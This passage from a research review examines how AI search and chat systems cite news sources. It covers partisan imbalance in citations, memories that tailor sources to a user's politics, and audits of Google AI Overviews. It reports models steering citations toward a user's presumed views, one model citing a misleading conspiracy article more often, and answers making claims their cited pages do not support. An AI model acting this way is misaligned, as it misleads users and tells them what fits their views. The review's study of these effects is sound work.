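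Wrong verdicts also changed how much people trusted headlines. When a chatbot called a true headline false, trust fell by about one point, as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. Calling a false headline true increased trust by 0.45 points in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second. Chatbots probably made most of their mistakes on harder headlines, so these figures aren't a comparison of right and wrong verdicts on the same headline. Still, citing sources did not prevent the errors from misleading people.

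He et al. didn't isolate the effect of the cited outlet, because they also told each chatbot to adopt a left-leaning or right-leaning persona. Both chatbots had to cite a fact-checking organization such as Snopes where possible, which gave readers of either one a common source.

*Citation Choices in AI-Generated Fact-Checking* (Zhu, Cheng and Chen, 2026) varied the cited source more directly. Its 682 American participants read a false story that suited either their own side or the other. An AI fact-check then cited a source from their side, a source from the opposing side, or a third party. The source's politics mattered only in some combinations. A source from the reader's own side made the correction more effective when the false story also suited that side.

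This makes sense if readers consider what a source has to gain. A Republican may dismiss a liberal outlet's criticism of a story that flatters Republicans, but a conservative outlet has less reason to reject the story unless it is false. If the six groups were equal in size, each had about 114 people, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.37 standard deviations or more between two groups. It could easily have missed smaller effects in the other combinations.

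Opposing sources can also be useful. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* describes an experiment without AI answers in which 216 people saw warnings from openly partisan fact-checkers. The warnings reduced belief in false political claims and didn't backfire.

The experiments that vary the politics of sources in AI answers concern fact-checks of news stories. None seems to keep the text of an answer about a policy question fixed, change only the partisan outlet or expert it cites, and measure attitudes. The fact-checking results may understate how much sources matter in answers about policy questions. A fact-check gives readers a verdict and an explanation, so they have less reason to rely on the source's name. An answer about universal health care has no verdict of "true" or "false", and Chaiken and Ledgerwood's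 account suggests that a source can influence careful readers more when the arguments are mixed.

### What deployed systems cite

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) examined which news outlets AI search systems cite, using about 24,000 conversations from a website where users compare two systems' answers. The answers came from 12 models by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity between March and May 2025 and contained 366,087 citations, 9% of which pointed to news outlets. The table gives shares of each company's news citations.

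| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| High-quality outlets | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| The company's 20 most cited outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |

Most of the remaining citations went to outlets in the political centre. OpenAI's models cited two news agencies heavily. Reuters received 22.8% of their news citations and the Associated Press 12.2%.

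The political scores are based on which websites registered Democrats and Republicans shared on Twitter, not on what the outlets published. They classify Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet jokes, and RBC, a Russian business news site, as left-leaning. The figures for left-leaning outlets therefore overstate how much partisan material users saw. But the scarcity of right-leaning outlets is striking, even though most of the questions weren't political.

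Search technology may contribute to the imbalance. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that sources leaned left on average in every engine it tested, including traditional ones. Fact-checking may also contribute, since AI systems often cite fact-checking sites when they check political claims. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that GPT models with web search cited PolitiFact most often and tended to choose highly credible sources that leaned left.

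Studies disagree about whether AI answers cite better sources than ordinary search. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) found that Google's AI Overviews cited less credible websites on average. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found the opposite when it compared the overviews with all the links on the first page of results. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, sources in the overviews averaged 0.73 and the other links 0.61. The overviews' sources were slightly less credible than the top three links, however, so the comparison depends partly on how far down the page a person would otherwise have read.

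A system's citations can also be politically balanced on one measure and still leave out a major source. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examined an Icelandic public service that answers questions with AI. In 287 answers based on web searches, the service never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. On a scale from nationalist to internationalist, the average audience of the news outlets it did cite was close to the population.

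Users may not penalize AI systems for their choice of news outlets. In 1,534 comparisons between answers that both cited news, Yang found no significant link between users' preferences and the political leaning or quality of the outlets. But so few citations went to right-leaning outlets that we can't tell from this data how users would react to more of them. Users may also prefer an answer without trusting it or agreeing with it.

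### Memories of a user's politics

Some AI systems store short notes about their users, called memories, and add them to later conversations. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) tested whether a one-sentence memory changes the sources an AI model cites. Hagar gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic a search tool and asked them five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, such as whether fraud was likely to play a role.

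Every search for a given question returned the same ten articles: three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and one that contained a false claim or conspiracy theory. The experiment varied only the assistant's memory of the user. Some memories included the user's political party, favourite publisher or job, and one contained only the fact that the user kept a houseplant on their desk. Repeating each combination ten times produced 3,000 answers.

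Hagar measured the political balance of the first three sources in each answer by subtracting left-leaning sources from right-leaning ones and dividing by the number of sources. A memory that the user was a Republican shifted the balance to the right by 0.125 on average. Replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one shifts it by two-thirds, so the effect equals one such replacement in about every five answers. A memory that the user was a Democrat shifted the balance to the left by 0.035, which wasn't significant.

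The models already leaned left without any memory, so they had less room to move further left. Since the search results were balanced, the lean in AI citations can't come only from what a search engine returns. However, the models may have been responding to the articles' quality or relevance as well as their politics.

Naming a publisher had a much larger effect. When the memory included a publisher the user liked to read, that publisher was 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources. Memories that the user was a college professor or a real estate broker had no significant effect, so there was no clear sign that the models guessed a user's politics from their occupation.

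Another memory described the user as distrusting mainstream media and developing a theory about problems with the integrity of the election. It shifted sources to the right about as much as the Republican memory did. It also made models cite the misleading article in 6.3 more answers out of every 100, mostly because of Claude Opus 5.5, which cited it in 54% of answers with this memory and 24% without any memory. OpenAI's models never cited it. An answer may cite the article without endorsing it, for example to refute a conspiracy theory. Because the memory combined distrust of the media with interest in a disputed claim, we can't tell which one mattered.

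Commercial products could tailor sources more or less than this. The search results here were fixed, but a system that rewrites its search queries to suit the user could find different pages. On the other hand, a company could tell its system to ignore what it remembers about the user's politics when it chooses sources.

### How tailored sources could affect agreement and learning

Suppose an AI system remembers that Dana likes a left-leaning newspaper. When she asks about universal health care, the source cards beside the answer come from that newspaper and similar outlets. She trusts them, so she accepts their figures more readily, and her agreement rises from 4 to 5. More varied sources might have included one she rarely reads, with a forecast that coverage would raise spending. She might have rejected the forecast, but she would have known about it, and the conflict between sources would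 have given her a reason to remember who made each claim.

Tailored sources could also make Dana feel better informed, because nothing she read made the question look harder. So her agreement and self-rated knowledge could rise while her score on a quiz about both sides' arguments fell.

No experiment seems to have tested this whole sequence, but parts of it have some support. In *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, slanted information in AI search results strongly affected attitudes to ranked-choice voting, while a flattering tone had a smaller effect. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Claire and Chandrasekharan, 2026) cites research by Sharma and colleagues showing that conversational AI search can lead people to seek more information that fits their views than conventional search does, particularly when the system reinforces those views.

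People may also choose sources that match their politics. When He and colleagues let participants choose a chatbot, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. This choice put some participants at a disadvantage, because the right-leaning chatbot recognized true headlines less often (80% to 86% of the time, compared with 88% to 91%). People can thus prefer sources that share their views even if those sources do little to make the answer more convincing.

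The size of any effect on agreement would depend on how often tailoring changes the sources a reader sees. If swapping one unfriendly source for a friendly one raised agreement by 0.1 standard deviations (a figure invented for illustration), the Republican memory in Hagar's experiment would raise it by only about 0.02 on average. A memory that names a favourite publisher would change the sources more often, and effects could build up over many conversations.

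Tailoring can also help people learn. Zhu and colleagues' result suggests that readers accept an unwelcome correction more easily from their own side. When a fact is inconvenient for conservatives, a system could look for a conservative source that reports it, and it could do the same for liberals with liberal sources. Tailoring becomes dangerous when the system tailors the facts as well as the outlets. Hagar measured which articles the models cited but not whether the answers reached different conclusions, so the experiment can't show whether the models tailored only the outlets or the facts too.

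### Publishers' efforts to earn citations

Publishers also design web pages so that AI systems will cite them, a practice called generative engine optimization. A growing industry sells advice on how to do this. Common recommendations include adding a list of frequently asked questions, a summary box or information about the author.

*What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) tested advice on getting pages cited by AI, using 158,099 answers to commercial questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Across different websites, pages with a list of frequently asked questions received 18% more citations. Among pages on the same website, the lists made no significant difference, and neither did summary boxes or author information. Frequently cited websites seem to use these features more, which makes the features look effective.

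Among pages on the same website, those whose best-matching paragraph was one standard deviation closer to a question people ask received about 15% more citations. Whether ChatGPT's own search retrieved a page explained 32% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations, compared with 2.8% for the page's features.

These results come from questions about products such as home internet. If political questions work the same way, a campaign group could get cited by publishing pages that closely match what voters ask, even if it is no better a source than its rivals. Readers who take a citation as independent endorsement would then be responding partly to the group's marketing.

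### Claims that the cited pages don't support

A reputable source helps a reader only if it says what the sentence citing it says. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that only about half of the sentences in AI search engines' answers were fully supported by their citations. In 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from articles and asked them to identify the articles. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Companies have since replaced the systems tested in each study.

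Xu and colleagues audited AI Overviews more recently. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they ran 55,393 trending searches on Google in the United States, each in a fresh browser with no search history. Google showed an AI Overview for 7,583 of them. They saved each overview and the text of the pages it cited. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, then divided the overviews into 98,020 factual claims and compared each claim with all the pages cited in the same overview.

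| Result | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | A film director won his first Oscar |
| Supported only in broader terms | 4.4% | The time an awards show would end, inferred from earlier years |
| Cited pages conflict | 1.4% | Two pages give different release years for a film |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% | A space mission would orbit the Moon, when the page said it would only fly around it |
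| Not in any cited page | 7.0% | A particular website sells tickets for a festival |

The last three rows add up to 11.0% before rounding, or about one claim in nine. An unsupported claim can still be true. For example, the website may well sell tickets for the festival, but a reader couldn't confirm that from the cited pages.

Two people checked the method by reviewing 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 from each row, and their final judgements matched 98 of them. When the model split the overviews into claims, it rarely invented any, but it missed about 17% of the facts. If the missed facts were supported more or less often than the rest, the true rate would differ from 11%.

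Some of the apparent failures come from the study's method. The researchers couldn't read cited posts and videos on platforms such as Facebook and YouTube, so they counted a claim as unsupported if only those sources could have supported it. If the sources did support all of those claims, the rate of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Pages about the weather and school closures also changed before the researchers saved them, which made accurate overviews look wrong.

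The test was lenient in one respect: it counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview backed it up, even if the citation attached to the sentence led to a different page. A reader who opened only the attached citation would sometimes not find that support, so the share of sentences supported by their own citations could be lower than 89%.

The figure for politics is more relevant to controversial topics than the overall figure. About 93.7% of claims in political overviews had support, so about one in 16 did not. However, Google showed overviews for only 7.5% of political searches, so the category contains 162 overviews. Trending political searches also often concern the day's news, so their overviews may contain different kinds of errors from an answer about the merits of universal health care.

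Xu and colleagues also found little connection between the quality of the sources and whether they supported the claims. This limits what a reader can learn from source cards that show only an outlet's name. Dana might see three respected institutions beside an answer and reasonably conclude that the system found good pages, but she wouldn't know whether it had summarized them correctly.

### How often a reader would examine the faulty citation

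Readers seem to react little when citations don't support the claims, probably because they seldom discover it. Ding and colleagues found that readers trusted answers only slightly less when the citations were random, and Li and Aral found almost no loss of trust when one reference was faulty.

Suppose an answer makes nine claims, each with its own citation, and one of the cited pages doesn't support its claim. Suppose also that readers check a citation on 10% of answers, close to the rate Ding and colleagues observed, and pick that citation at random. They would then check the faulty one in about 1% of such answers (0.10 × 1/9 ≈ 0.011).

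The result is only illustrative, because the two main figures come from different settings. The rate of unsupported claims comes from Google's overviews, which typically had 12 claims and eight cited pages. The checking rate comes from an experiment with three-sentence answers and counts mouse hovers, not opened pages. If we instead used the click rate of about 1% that Pew Research Center recorded for links in AI summaries, the chance would be about 0.1%.

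Readers also don't pick citations to check at random. They may check a claim because it surprises them, and surprising claims may be wrong more often. If a reader were three times as likely to pick the faulty citation as any other, she would pick it in 3 out of 11 checks, and the share of answers in which she checks it would rise to about 2.7%.

Unsupported claims aren't spread evenly either. Of Google's overviews, 42% had none. If every overview had 13 claims, each with the same 11% chance of lacking support, only about 22% would have had none. Some overviews were therefore much worse than average, and in about 3%, more than half the claims lacked support. Checking a single claim would probably reveal a problem in one of those overviews but find nothing wrong in most others.

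Finally, a reader can check a faulty citation without noticing the fault. The most common problem in the audit was a claim that didn't appear on any cited page. To discover this, a reader has to search the whole page, and many would give up and assume they had missed the claim. Among 10,000 readers of the nine-claim answer, about 110 would look at the faulty citation, and only some of them would notice the fault.
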